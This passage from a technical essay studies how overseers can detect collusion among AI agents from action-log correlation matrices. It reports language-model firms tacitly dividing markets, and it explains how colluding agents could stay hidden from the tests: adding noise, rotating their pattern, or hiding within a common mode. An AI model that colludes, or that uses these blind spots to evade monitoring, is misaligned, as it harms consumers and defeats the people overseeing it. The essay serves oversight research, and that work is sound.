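Even when the overseer knows that agents influence one another, the matrix may not show which one leads. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 0.25 between A and C. These values fit three cases equally well: A influences B and B influences C, C influences B and B influences A, or B influences both A and C. Statisticians call such models equivalent, and *Data-Driven Learning of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Gaussian Linear Structural Equation Models* (2026) explains that the likelihood of the data cannot distinguish them when the relationships are linear and the noise is normal.

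### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski called a similar difficulty the reflection problem. People in the same group tend to behave alike, either because behaviour spreads within the group or because its members have similar surroundings and characteristics. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares this to watching a person and their mirror image move almost simultaneously. An observer who knew nothing of optics could not tell whether one caused the other's movements or both responded to something else, however often they moved.

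A longer log lowers the detection threshold, but it does not solve the reflection problem. Both explanations predict the same correlation matrix, and a longer log only makes the estimate of that matrix more precise.

The problem can persist even if the overseer knows what the shared input is. In the basic model of Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, a person's expected behaviour is β times the group's average behaviour plus γ times some observed influence z. (β corresponds to c above.) If everyone in the group has the same z, solving for the average gives

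expected behaviour = γz/(1 − β)

and the data reveal only the ratio γ/(1 − β). Suppose some agents respond to a price change with strength 1 and ignore one another. Others respond to the price with strength 0.29 and to the group's average with strength 0.71. The ratio is 1 in both cases. An overseer who knew exactly which prices the agents saw still could not tell how much of their common movement was imitation.

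Manski also shows that β remains undetermined in the opposite case, where z varies between individuals but has the same average in every group. Estimating β requires influences that are "moderately" related to group membership. He further shows that a researcher who doesn't know each person's reference group cannot infer it from behaviour alone, or even tell whether social influence exists. An overseer who doesn't know which agents read one another's output is in the same position.

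The model with 200 agents is a particularly hard case because each agent responds to an average that includes itself. *Social Interactions in Endogenous Groups* (2023) explains that the usual methods fail for such averages but can work if each agent responds to particular others. Suppose C reads B's messages and B reads A's, but C never sees A's. If only A gets a new prompt and C's behaviour then changes, the effect must have passed through B. *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model* (2026) sets out the conditions for this approach, which include a known network and observed characteristics of its members.

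*Who Matters to Whom?* (2026) restates Manski's message in more general terms as a need for "excluded variation", meaning changes in an agent's peers that do not also affect the agent directly. Experiments on individual agents or on the links between them can produce such changes. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) gives frequent measurements over time as another way to tell influence from a common cause. The correlation matrix contains none of this information.

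### Whether the eigenvector reveals the cause

One objection is that few inputs reach every agent, so if an eigenvector is concentrated on the 20 subscribers to a news feed, the feed seems to explain their correlation.

But the 20 subscribers might also influence one another, and the table above gives the strength of response that would produce the same eigenvector. The overseer can rule out particular inputs. If none of the agents with large weights subscribes to a feed, that feed isn't making them move together. If they all subscribe, the feed is a good candidate, but the agents might also be replying to one another's comments on it.

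Influence that runs mainly in one direction can also produce an outlier below the bulk. Suppose 20 agents each copy a leader with strength 0.5 and add noise with the same variance as the leader's series. The group's true correlation matrix then has one eigenvalue of about 5.7 and another of 0.14. The small one arises because subtracting the right multiple of the followers' total from the leader's series leaves very little variation. In an 800-bin log, these would appear as outliers near 6.0 and 0.10, one on each side of the bulk. A shared input that affects 21 agents equally would produce only the upper outlier.

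This difference in the matrix is real, but it shows only that one agent is central. The correlations would be exactly the same if the "leader" merely republished a news feed and the other 20 agents read that feed directly, without ever seeing the leader's posts.

### Spectra of coupled networks

A more serious objection is that agents seldom respond to the average of everyone. They are more likely to respond to particular others, and work on networks of nerve cells shows that this can change the whole spectrum. Hu and Sompolinsky (2022), in *The spectrum of covariance matrices of randomly connected recurrent neuronal networks*, start from the formula

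C = σ²(I − J)⁻¹(I − J)⁻ᵀ

where C is the covariance matrix, σ² the variance of each cell's own noise, and J the table of effects of each cell on each other cell. (The superscript −T means that the inverse is also transposed.) The formula applies to bins that are long compared with the cells' reactions. It also approximates a model in which each event makes later events elsewhere more or less likely, so it suits counts of agents' actions. If every entry of J is c/N, it gives the model of 200 agents responding to their average.

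Hu and Sompolinsky instead draw the entries of J at random, with mean zero and variance g²/N. The number g measures the strength of coupling and has to stay below 1, or the activity becomes unstable. For a large network, the eigenvalues of C then fill the range between

x± = [2 + 5g² − g⁴/4 ± (g/4)(8 + g²)^(3/2)] / [2(1 − g²)³]

and their mean is 1/(1 − g²). Standardising the series divides the eigenvalues by that mean. Sparse random networks can have the same bulk.

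Suppose each of the 200 agents responds to 40 others with strength 0.08, copying half of them and doing the opposite of the other half. Then g is about 0.5, and a typical pair of agents has a correlation of about 0.06, either positive or negative. In a large network with g = 0.5, the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix would run from 0.24 to 5.5 even with unlimited data. With g = 0.7, they would run from 0.12 to 16.8.

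These eigenvalues thin out gradually towards the top, with no gap between the bulk and a few outliers. Hu and Sompolinsky warn that the scattered large ones could be "mistaken for statistical outliers". An overseer who used the Marchenko-Pastur edge of 2.25 as a threshold would correctly reject independence, but might then infer several groups of agents where there are none.

The spectrum therefore gives some information about the cause. A single shared input produces one outlier above an otherwise ordinary bulk, whereas random coupling produces a broad tail. *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* obtains a similar tail from independent noise and random interactions, without a common input. Hu and Sompolinsky fitted their spectrum to recordings of zebrafish larvae that were not watching any stimulus. With one adjustable coupling parameter, it matched several clusters of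 neurons significantly better than the Marchenko-Pastur law did. That comparison rules out independent noise but does not test the model against many shared inputs.

*Covariance Spectrum in Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends the theory to neurons with nonlinear responses and describes the fitted coupling strength as a potential marker for interpreting brain recordings, including those of Parkinson's patients. An overseer could estimate the same quantity for a population of agents, but it would measure coupling only if coupling caused the correlations.

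The result also depends on the width of the bins. *Stationary covariance spectra of discrete-time non-normal random recurrent dynamics* (Zavatone-Veth, 2026) derives the spectrum for networks whose members respond one time step later. With the same coupling as in the example of 40 contacts, the typical correlation between two agents falls from 0.06 to about 0.02, below the sampling noise of 0.035 in an 800-bin log. Close to instability, the number of large eigenvalues falls off as the power −3/2 of their size, instead of −5/3. An overseer should therefore be careful about inferring the type of network from the shape of the tail.

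Some coupled networks have no such tail. Hu and Sompolinsky consider a ring of neurons whose long-range connections vary smoothly with distance. Almost all the eigenvalues equal 1 and a few are large, a pattern that a handful of shared inputs would also produce.

In fact, either kind of cause can reproduce any correlation matrix that has no zero eigenvalues. For shared inputs, the overseer can assign one input to each eigenvector, let each agent respond in proportion to its weight, and give all the agents equal noise. For mutual influence, setting J = I − C^(−1/2) and σ² = 1 in the formula returns the chosen matrix exactly. (This J includes responses of agents to their own activity, but unequal noise can replace them.)

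Imitating random coupling in this way could take as many as 199 separate inputs, each affecting the agents with its own pattern of strengths. That would be implausible for agents that see only one price, but much less so for agents that browse the web. A broad tail can therefore be reasonable evidence of mutual influence if the overseer knows that the agents share few inputs, but the overseer has to learn this from a source other than the matrix.

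### Agents that take turns

Colluding agents need not act at the same time, as with the five bidders who take strict turns, one in each time bin. Each agent bids in a fifth of the bins, so its series has variance 1/5 × 4/5 = 0.16. No two ever bid in the same bin, so each pair has covariance 0 − (1/5)² = −0.04. Dividing by the variance gives the correlation of −1/4 used earlier.

One of the five eigenvalues is then 0 and the other four are 1.25. A true eigenvalue must exceed 1.5 to produce an upper outlier in the 800-bin log, so none appears. For k agents taking turns, the upper eigenvalues are k/(k − 1), which exceeds 1.5 only when k = 2.

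The zero eigenvalue stands out below the bulk, and the outlier would remain visible even if the agents occasionally ignored the rota. If each agent bids independently in a share s of the bins, at the same average rate, every correlation between them becomes −(1 − s)/4 and the lowest eigenvalue is s.

A lower outlier requires a true eigenvalue below 1 − √q. With 800 bins, the ring can therefore break its rota almost half the time and still leave an outlier, although cases near that limit would be hard to detect. With 250 bins, this falls to about 11% of the time. With 200 bins or fewer, the lower edge is useless.

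Legitimate arrangements produce low eigenvalues too. A job queue that hands each task to one of five agents also makes them act one at a time, which gives the same correlations of −1/4. An outlier below the lower edge, like one above the upper edge, therefore doesn't by itself show collusion.

The result also depends on what the overseer logs. In many rigged auctions, the designated losers still submit bids that are deliberately too high to win. The members would appear to take turns in a log of wins, but might all appear active at the same time in a log of bids. Economists who look for such cartels often compare the bids themselves. Idowu and colleagues cite a study of past cartel cases in which classifiers used the distribution of bids and signs of rotation to reliably separate collusive tenders from competitive ones. They also point out that such comparisons are difficult for new uses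 of AI, because overseers may not know what competitive behaviour looks like.

### Divided markets

Competitors can also collude by staying out of one another's markets. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested this with two language-model agents acting as firms that could each produce two goods. Each good's price fell as the firms' total output of it rose. In the main experiment, each firm could make one good for 40 per unit and the other for 50. The agents played 50 rounds without knowing how many there would be, and could not communicate. They could see market data from the previous 15 rounds, and each could write plans and insights for itself to read in the next round.

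In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up as the only producer of one good. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid, was about 73% of its level under ordinary competition. Outright monopoly by the cheaper producer of each good would have left about 67%. *Institutional AI* (2026), which uses the same game to test ways of governing the agents, notes that the market divided in all ten reported runs with unequal costs.

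Firms can specialise without colluding, since it makes sense for each to concentrate on what it produces more cheaply. However, the firms also divided the markets when the costs were 49 and 50, a difference too small to justify leaving a profitable market. Many of the six models tested could divide markets, but only a few also restricted output enough to harm consumers.

Lin and colleagues found that agents never re-entered a market they had left, although re-entering would have raised their short-run profits. They interpret this as an implicit understanding that the other firm would retaliate. Inertia could also explain it, because an agent that keeps following its earlier plans would stay out too.

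Once the markets have divided, the correlation matrix contains almost no trace of the arrangement. If a firm produces none of a good in any bin, its series for that good has zero variance, so the overseer cannot standardise it, and dropping it removes evidence of the arrangement. If each firm's output of its own good varies a little for unrelated reasons, the correlation between the two firms is zero. Only the division itself might be visible, as one firm's output of a good falls while the other's rises, and an overseer who started the log a day later would miss it.

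### Algorithmic pricing and variance screens

The pricing programs that learned to overcharge in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, which learns the value of each action by trial and error. Lin and colleagues report that in related work such programs colluded even when they could not see one another's prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a study by Fish and colleagues of whether language models also collude without being told to. According to Lin and colleagues, the models can, even when they cannot communicate.

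*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most such studies use identical or nearly identical agents. In the paper's model, collusion is harder to sustain when some agents are more patient than others, because an impatient agent gains more from undercutting the rest. A shared AI model can explain correlated behaviour without collusion, but it may also make collusion easier, so finding that all the members of a group run on the same one is not enough to clear them.

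Whether price-fixing produces correlation depends on how the agents do it. In a note on cartel screens, the consultancy Oxera (2018) lists higher correlation between competitors' prices as one possible sign of collusion, along with stable market shares and a weaker link between prices and costs. But it also lists low volatility, and if a group holds its prices constant, there is no co-movement to measure.

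Standardising removes the average price and its variability, two of the things a cartel is most likely to change. *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005) studied suppliers who rigged their bids to sell frozen perch to the US military in the late 1980s. After the cartel collapsed, the average price fell by 16%, from $3.54 to $2.97 a pound, and its standard deviation rose from 8 cents to 28. The variability of fresh perch costs also rose, but only by about half.

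To explain steady cartel prices, Abrantes-Metz and colleagues cite models in which agreeing on a new price is costly, and one in which members pass on only part of any change in costs to avoid making customers suspicious. Passing on less of each change can make the correlations between members' prices fall when a cartel forms. Suppose 20 competing agents each set a price equal to a common cost plus their own noise, and the cost and the noise have equal variance. The pairwise correlation is 0.5 and the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 10.5. If the agents form a cartel and pass on only a fifth of each change in cost, with the same noise as before, the correlation drops to 0.04 and the eigenvalue to 1.7. An overseer who watched only for rising eigenvalues would conclude that the agents had become more independent.

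Abrantes-Metz and colleagues propose a variance screen, which looks for groups of sellers with high prices and an unusually low coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). In the perch case, this coefficient rose from 0.022 to 0.095 when the cartel ended. They then applied the screen to daily prices from more than 260 petrol stations around Louisville between 1996 and 2002, and found no clusters of neighbouring stations that fit this pattern. The highest coefficient at any station was only about one and a half times the lowest, compared with a fourfold change for perch.

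The stations may have been competing, but Abrantes-Metz and colleagues acknowledge that the screen could have missed a cartel. The screen's main empirical support comes from one product in one conspiracy. They also report that a unit the US Department of Justice ran in the 1970s to investigate identical bids uncovered no conspiracies in six years. They remain unsure whether screening is a good use of enforcers' resources.

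An overseer of AI agents can run a variance screen with almost no extra work, because the means and standard deviations are already part of the calculation and only need to be examined before standardising. Low variance can also have innocent causes, such as an operator setting one price policy for all its agents, much as some oil companies set prices centrally for their own stations. Agents could also learn to evade detection. Idowu and colleagues suggest that they might add noise to make their actions less correlated, or change their pattern of collusion over time. Noise would also raise the variance of steady prices, so it could defeat both the correlation test and the variance screen, although agents that vary their prices at random would probably give up some of the profit from colluding.

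## How far AI agents act alike without any contact

Shared models and shared inputs produce outliers even without collusion, so an alarm for collusion has to allow for them. Recent experiments have measured how strongly separate models and agents correlate. If every pair among N agents has correlation ρ, an overseer would see an eigenvalue of 1 + (N − 1)ρ.

### The effective number of independent agents

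If N independent series each have variance 1, their average has variance 1/N. If every pair has a correlation of ρ instead, the average has variance (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The effective number of independent agents is the number of independent series whose average would vary this much:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

When ρ is positive, the denominator is the top eigenvalue, so N_eff is N divided by that eigenvalue. For 200 agents with a correlation of 0.05, the eigenvalue is 10.95 and the effective number is about 18. For 2,000 agents at the same correlation, the eigenvalue is 101, but the effective number is only 19.8 because it cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here.

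### Errors on the same questions

Two accurate models often agree because both are right. To exclude this kind of agreement, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, which uses four-option questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, against 33% if picked at random. For 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% at random.

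If the three wrong options on Helm are equally popular overall, a 60% match rate corresponds to a correlation of (0.60 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3), or 0.4, between two models' choices of a given wrong option. A correlation of 0.4 among all 71 models would give a top eigenvalue of 29. (This is a rough conversion, since it ignores every question that either model got right.)

On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 14 percentage points more often, while a shared developer added only 2 points. On HuggingFace, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared developer 7 and a shared architecture 8. Models can also be connected in ways their public labels don't show. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly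 stated link between them.

The same study simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which ranked applicants for the same job with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, the figure would have been 0.3%.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The paper reports an average correlation of 0.391 between two models' errors, which gives an effective number of 2.18.

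Suppose an overseer treated the nine judges as agents and the 1,000 items as time bins. The ratio q would be 0.009, and the upper edge for independent judges would be 1.20. If every pair of judges had the same correlation of 0.391, the top eigenvalue would be 1 + 8 × 0.391, or 4.13. The measured one was 4.17, about 120 Tracy-Widom scale units above the edge, even though each model answered alone.

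Some items are harder than others, which makes errors coincide even among otherwise unrelated models. Kohli estimated this effect by sorting the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, then shuffling each judge's errors within each group. The average correlation fell by 0.33 to 0.06. With nine judges, a correlation of 0.06 still implies an eigenvalue of about 1.5, so shared difficulty would be enough to trigger the test. Difficulty may also explain some of the other 0.33, because three groups measure it only coarsely and an item can be hard for models without dividing people.

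Choosing models from different companies lowered the correlation only slightly. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families, led by Claude and Gemini at 0.60. Rewording the prompt had almost no effect, while asking the models to reason step by step raised the average to 0.456. People were more independent than the models, as Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies correlations of 0.08 to 0.16.

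Copies of one model act more alike than different models do. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran four small models several times each on questions about common misconceptions. Errors in these separate runs had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. They also let copies of one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, bet against one another in a market where each could see the current price. The correlation there was between 0.64 and 0.70, compared with 0.59 for separate runs of that model. Contact through the price may explain the difference, but most of the correlation was present without it.

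The effective number in these markets stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 whether there were 5 agents or 40. Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training step that steers a model towards the answers people prefer. In one family of models it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. Giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

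Agents told to bet against the truth had a correlation of only 0.34 with one another, about half that of the honest agents. In a mixed population, the honest agents would therefore produce the larger eigenvalue unless they were heavily outnumbered.

The table gives the eigenvalues that these correlations imply and those from a trading experiment described in the next part. The last column applies each correlation to 200 agents, for which the edge in the running example is 2.25.

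| Experiment | N | Average correlation | Upper edge | Top eigenvalue | Effective number | Top eigenvalue for 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine judges | 9 | 0.39 | 1.20 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 79 |
| Begin and colleagues, different models | 10 | 0.40 | 2.09 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 80 |
| Begin and colleagues, same model | 10 | 0.68 | 2.09 | 7.1 | 1.4 | 136 |
| Ross and colleagues, trading decisions | 7 | 0.48 | 1.77 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 96 |

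An action log will usually contain much weaker correlations than these, because deployed agents mostly work on different tasks. In the experiments, every model faced the same question, which is like 200 agents receiving the same task in the same time bin. If shared tasks account for an eighth of the variance in each agent's activity, and responses to them have a correlation of 0.4, the overall correlation is 0.4/8, or 0.05.

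### Trading on the same information

A log of trades records actions rather than errors, and agents can make similar trades for good reasons. If a share worth $120 sells for $100, any sensible trader will buy it. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, therefore tried to remove this common response before measuring similarity. Their method has four steps:

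1. Give seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which differ in the gap between price and true value, in recent price movements, in volatility and in analysts' views.
2. Average each model's action over five attempts at each scenario.
3. Regress each model's actions on the price gap, and keep the residuals (the part of each action that the gap does not explain).
4. Correlate the residuals for each of the 21 pairs of models.

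The variance of a single model's residual was 0.021. If the residuals were independent, averaging over more and more models would shrink the variance to zero. With an average correlation of ρ, the variance σ² of a single residual becomes

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

for the average of N models, and the second term does not depend on N. Ross and colleagues put this floor at 0.010, so ρ is 0.010/0.021, or about 0.48. Seven models with that correlation have a top eigenvalue of 3.9, against an edge of 1.77 for 64 scenarios.

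This correlation includes more than shared bias. The regression removed only the price gap, so the residuals still contain each model's response to price movements, volatility and analysts' views, and all seven models received the same information about these. Averaging five attempts also cancels some of each model's own randomness, so single decisions would be less correlated.

More capable pairs of models had more strongly correlated residuals. A pair's average capability accounted for roughly half of the variation in correlation, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. This fits the Helm results, but the 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because each model appears in six pairs. Weaker models may also be more erratic, which would lower their correlations even if their underlying tendencies were just as similar. If the trend is real, today's strongest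 models are probably more alike than those in the table, most of which are older or smaller.

The same researchers then put traders based on language models into a simulated market for one stock, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. With ordinary commentary, a larger share of model-based traders brought the price closer to its true value. In another version, every trader received eight comments each round claiming that the stock's stated fair value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. They had sold together because they had read the same text. (They also saw a price that their own orders moved, so this market was not entirely free of contact.)

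Agents can agree almost completely without this showing much in a correlation matrix. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately for daily calls on 24 large US stocks. When all three made a call on the same stock, all three calls were Buy at least 95% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which gives a top eigenvalue of 2.92 out of 3 and an effective number of 1.03 models.

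Three programs that always answered "Buy" would have an error correlation of 1, since they would all be right or wrong together. In an action log, their constant series would drop out of the analysis, as happens with firms that stay out of a divided market. The eigenvalue test can therefore barely detect a lasting bias that all the agents share, however much damage it does. The 97% that Zhang reports for calm markets also overstates how often the models agreed, because it leaves out every case in which one of them recommended holding.

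The experiment closest to the running example is reported in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It also used 200 agents, each with a simulated account of $100,000 to trade at live market prices for seven days in October 2026. The agents came from four model families and worked in groups of ten. One group per family had no communication. Its members could not influence one another through the market either, because simulated orders do not move real prices.

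All ten isolated agents based on Claude Opus bought shares in the chip maker TSMC, and five of those purchases went through in the same second, when the market opened. A trade outside the main index fund counted as "in step" if another member of the group traded the same stock in the same direction within 30 minutes. In the isolated groups, 36% to 57% of trades were in step, compared with 50% to 88% in groups that could communicate.

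An alarm set at 50% would therefore have gone off for three of the four isolated groups. Communication did make a difference, since 15 of the 16 communicating groups scored higher than the isolated group of the same family. The gap was clearest for sales, where communicating groups scored 40% to 91% and isolated groups scored 14% to 53%. But there was only one group for each combination of model and type of communication, so some of these differences may be due to chance events in a group's history. The percentages also can't be converted directly into eigenvalues, because agents that trade more often will match more often by chance.

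All the agents also had the same basic instructions. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which similar prompts led to correlated trading. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a stress test in which shared prompts concentrated the agents' actions. It also reports that 12 of 15 published designs for trading agents use the same model family. Ren and colleagues found no study that measured correlations between the positions of agents trading in live markets, so the correlation of 0.05 in the running example is an assumption.

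### Experiments on herding

Some evidence seems to point the other way. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated a laboratory experiment on herding that originally used 32 financial professionals. Each participant receives a private signal about whether an asset is worth a lot or a little, sees what others have traded, and then decides whether to trade. Herding means ignoring the signal to follow the others.

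Across different versions of the experiment, the language models based 61% to 97% of their decisions on their private signal, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Information cascades, in which participants trade on others' actions instead of their own information, accounted for 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When the models joined a cascade, they tended to trade against the market trend.

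This result depends partly on the instructions. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximising profit, the models followed others when that was profitable, though not readily. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that the guided models also made more unprofitable cascade trades. A firm that tunes its agents for profit could therefore see more herding than the basic experiment suggests.

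Even so, the main finding is compatible with strong correlations. Herding here means that agents influence each other, and the experiment gave each participant a separate signal. Suppose 200 agents receive separate signals about the same stock, each signal is right 70% of the time, and every agent follows only its own. Any two agents will still have a correlation of (0.7 − 0.3)², or 0.16, because both signals reflect the same true value. The top eigenvalue is then about 33, without any herding. If the agents all read the same news instead, the correlation will be higher still.

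Visible disagreement does not rule out a common mode either. According to *TrustTrade* (2026), trading agents often made different decisions in identical market conditions. Two agents that buy and sell equally often, with a correlation of 0.05, will make opposite choices 47.5% of the time. An observer would hardly notice the difference from the 50% expected of independent agents, but the same correlation between every pair of 200 agents produces a largest eigenvalue of 10.95.

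### A weak common mode against a ring of 20

In the 800-bin log, sampling noise raises that eigenvalue slightly, from 10.95 to about 11.2. A colluding ring of 20 agents with a correlation of 0.1 produces an outlier near 3.3. The ring's outlier is smaller, even though its members are twice as strongly correlated, because each has only 19 partners instead of 199. A correlation of just under 0.01 across all 200 agents would match the ring's eigenvalue, and 0.0025 would reach the detection threshold. If responses to shared tasks have a correlation of 0.4, the agents would reach that threshold even with the tasks accounting for less than 1% of their variance.

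An alarm that goes off whenever the largest eigenvalue exceeds 2.27 will therefore go off for almost any population of similar agents. Raising the cut-off to 12 would stop this common mode from triggering the alarm, but the test would also miss the ring.

The ring remains visible despite the common mode, as it did with the stronger news feed in the earlier example. It becomes the second outlier, at about 2.9 instead of 3.3, which is still clearly above the edge of 2.14.

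Several model families make this harder. Ross and colleagues split the residuals into a part common to all agents, a part common to each family and a part unique to each agent. Suppose the 200 agents belong to four families of 50, with a correlation of 0.05 between families and 0.085 within them. (This is the same ratio as between the 0.40 and 0.68 that Begin and colleagues found.) The top eigenvalue is

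1 + 49 × 0.085 + 150 × 0.05 = 12.7

and the differences between families add three more, each equal to

1 + 49 × 0.085 − 50 × 0.05 = 2.7.

In the 800-bin log, those three eigenvalues would be near 3.0. A ring with five members in each family would produce the fifth-largest eigenvalue, near 2.8. Noise mixes eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are this close together, so the ring's members would no longer stand out clearly in any single eigenvector.

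## Ways to separate coordination from shared inputs

An overseer can't tell mutual influence from a shared input using the correlation matrix alone. They have to add something, such as a record of what the agents saw, an assumption about which agents influence which, the order in which the agents acted, or an experiment.

### Regression on logged inputs

An overseer who knows what the agents saw can try to remove its effect by regressing each agent's series on the logged inputs, such as price changes, the amount of news and the hour of the day, then standardising the residuals and running the eigenvalue test on them. Each input uses up about one bin's worth of data, so with p inputs, T − p replaces T in the formulas. In the running example, ten inputs raise the edge only from 2.25 to 2.26, but 200 (say, 20 inputs at ten time lags each) raise it to 2.49.

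An outlier in the residuals is evidence of coordination only if the regression removed all of the shared response. Suppose a news feed gives every pair of the 200 agents a correlation of 0.05, and the overseer's measure of the news has a correlation of 0.9 with what the agents read. The regression then removes 81% of the feed's effect. The rest leaves a correlation of about 0.01 between every pair, which is enough to produce an outlier near 3.3, as large as the one from 20 coordinating agents with a correlation of 0.1. If an input is missing from the log, its full effect stays in the residuals.

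Linear regression also misses responses that don't follow a straight line. Trading agents might place more orders whenever the price moves sharply, up or down. If rises and falls are equally common, the number of orders has no linear correlation with the price change, and the regression removes nothing. Adding the size of the move as a second input fixes this, but only if the overseer anticipates this kind of response.

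The problem is harder when the agents themselves move the input, as traders move a price. Regressing on the price then removes the effect of the ring's own trading as if it were an outside influence. The ring of 20 with a correlation of 0.3 has a true eigenvalue of 6.7. If the ring's orders account for half of the variance in price changes, the regression lowers that eigenvalue to 4.0. If they account for 90%, the eigenvalue falls just below 1 and the test no longer detects the ring.

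The same regression can make independent agents look coordinated. If all 200 agents act independently and their combined orders account for 80% of the variance in the price, the regression removes 80% of the variance of their total. This leaves an eigenvalue of 0.2, which is an outlier below the bulk. All the weights in its eigenvector have the same sign, just as they would for agents taking turns. It is safer to use the price at the start of each bin, before the agents acted, or a price from a market they don't trade in.

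### Subtracting the common mode

Without a log of inputs, the overseer can estimate the shared input from the agents themselves. The overseer uses regression to remove the first eigenvector's combined series from the agents' data, as Plerou and colleagues did for the stock market. Biely and Thurner (2008), in *Random matrix ensembles of time-lagged correlation matrices*, did this for five-minute returns of 400 stocks in the S&P 500, studying correlations between one stock's return and another's five minutes later. A map of the strongest links showed little grouping before the removal, but clear clusters matching industry sectors afterwards.

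The method treats whatever all the agents have in common as innocent. If all 200 agents collude, their collusion is the common mode, and the subtraction removes it. *Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels* (Imhof, 2017) describes a cartel in the Swiss canton of Ticino that included every road construction firm from 1999 to 2005. The firms held compulsory weekly meetings and rigged every contract. The competition authority found that road-building prices were significantly higher in Ticino than in the rest of the country, and that they kept rising there in 2002 while they fell elsewhere. An overseer who suspects a whole population of agents likewise needs a second population for comparison.

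The first eigenvector may also mostly reflect a coordinated ring rather than the common mode. If a feed gives most pairs a correlation of 0.02, and a ring of 20 agents has a correlation of 0.3, about 83% of the first eigenvector's squared weight falls on the ring. Subtracting that eigenvector would remove most of the evidence of the ring and leave the feed's effect in place. The participation number helps detect this case, because it is about 30 here and would be close to 200 for a common mode.

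### Splitting the inverse matrix

Another approach uses the inverse of the covariance matrix. For normally distributed series, the inverse's entry for two agents is zero exactly when they are independent given the actions of all the others. In the earlier chain, where A influences B and B influences C, the correlation between A and C is 0.25, but their entry in the inverse is zero. The inverse therefore shows which agents are directly linked, though not in which direction.

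Hidden inputs obscure this pattern by linking everyone. Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2012), in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*, use the fact that the inverse for the observed series then equals

S − L

where S contains the direct links between agents once the hidden inputs are held fixed, and L is the effect of those inputs. If few agents are directly linked, S is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. The rank of L (the number of separate patterns it contains) is at most the number of hidden inputs. For 200 agents whose only connection is a feed that gives every pair a correlation of 0.05, S has 1.05 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while every entry of L is 0.0048.

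To estimate the two parts from a measured covariance matrix C, Chandrasekaran and colleagues minimise

−log det(S − L) + tr((S − L)C) + λ(γ‖S‖₁ + tr L)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries of S. The first two terms measure how badly S − L fits the data. The penalty on S favours zeros, and the penalty on L favours a low rank. The overseer chooses λ and γ, which set the strength of the penalties. The problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution efficiently.

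A matrix can split in more than one way, so the method needs two conditions. No agent may have direct links to many others, because a densely connected group looks like the effect of a hidden input. Each hidden input must also affect many agents, because an input that reaches only three of them looks like three direct links. If the matrix is known exactly, μξ < ½ is sufficient for a unique split. The quantity μ is at most the largest number of non-zero entries in any row of S. The quantity ξ measures how concentrated L is, from 1 for an input that affects a single agent down to about √(h/N) for h inputs spread evenly over N agents. For one feed and 200 agents, ξ is at least about 0.07, so the condition guarantees a unique split only if each agent has direct links to no more than about six others.

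A ring of 20 agents that all coordinate with one another breaks this condition, and the method could easily put the ring into L as a hidden input. It could also put a feed with three subscribers into S as mutual influence. Either error could mislead an overseer looking for collusion. The method also can't distinguish 200 agents that share an input from 200 agents that respond to their own average, because both groups have the same covariance matrix. It works better when a few pairs or short chains of agents influence one another while a feed affects everyone.

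It also needs a lot of data. One version of the guarantee requires the number of bins to be at least a constant times d⁴N, where d is the largest number of non-zero entries in a row of S. For 200 agents with two links each, d⁴N is 16,200, while the running example has 800 bins. The constant is not known in practice, and the method may work with less. *Discussion* (2012), a published comment on the paper, includes a small simulation with as many observations as series. In it, adding the low-rank part did not improve on a purely sparse estimate, even though the data contained a hidden input.

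### Comparing bids with costs

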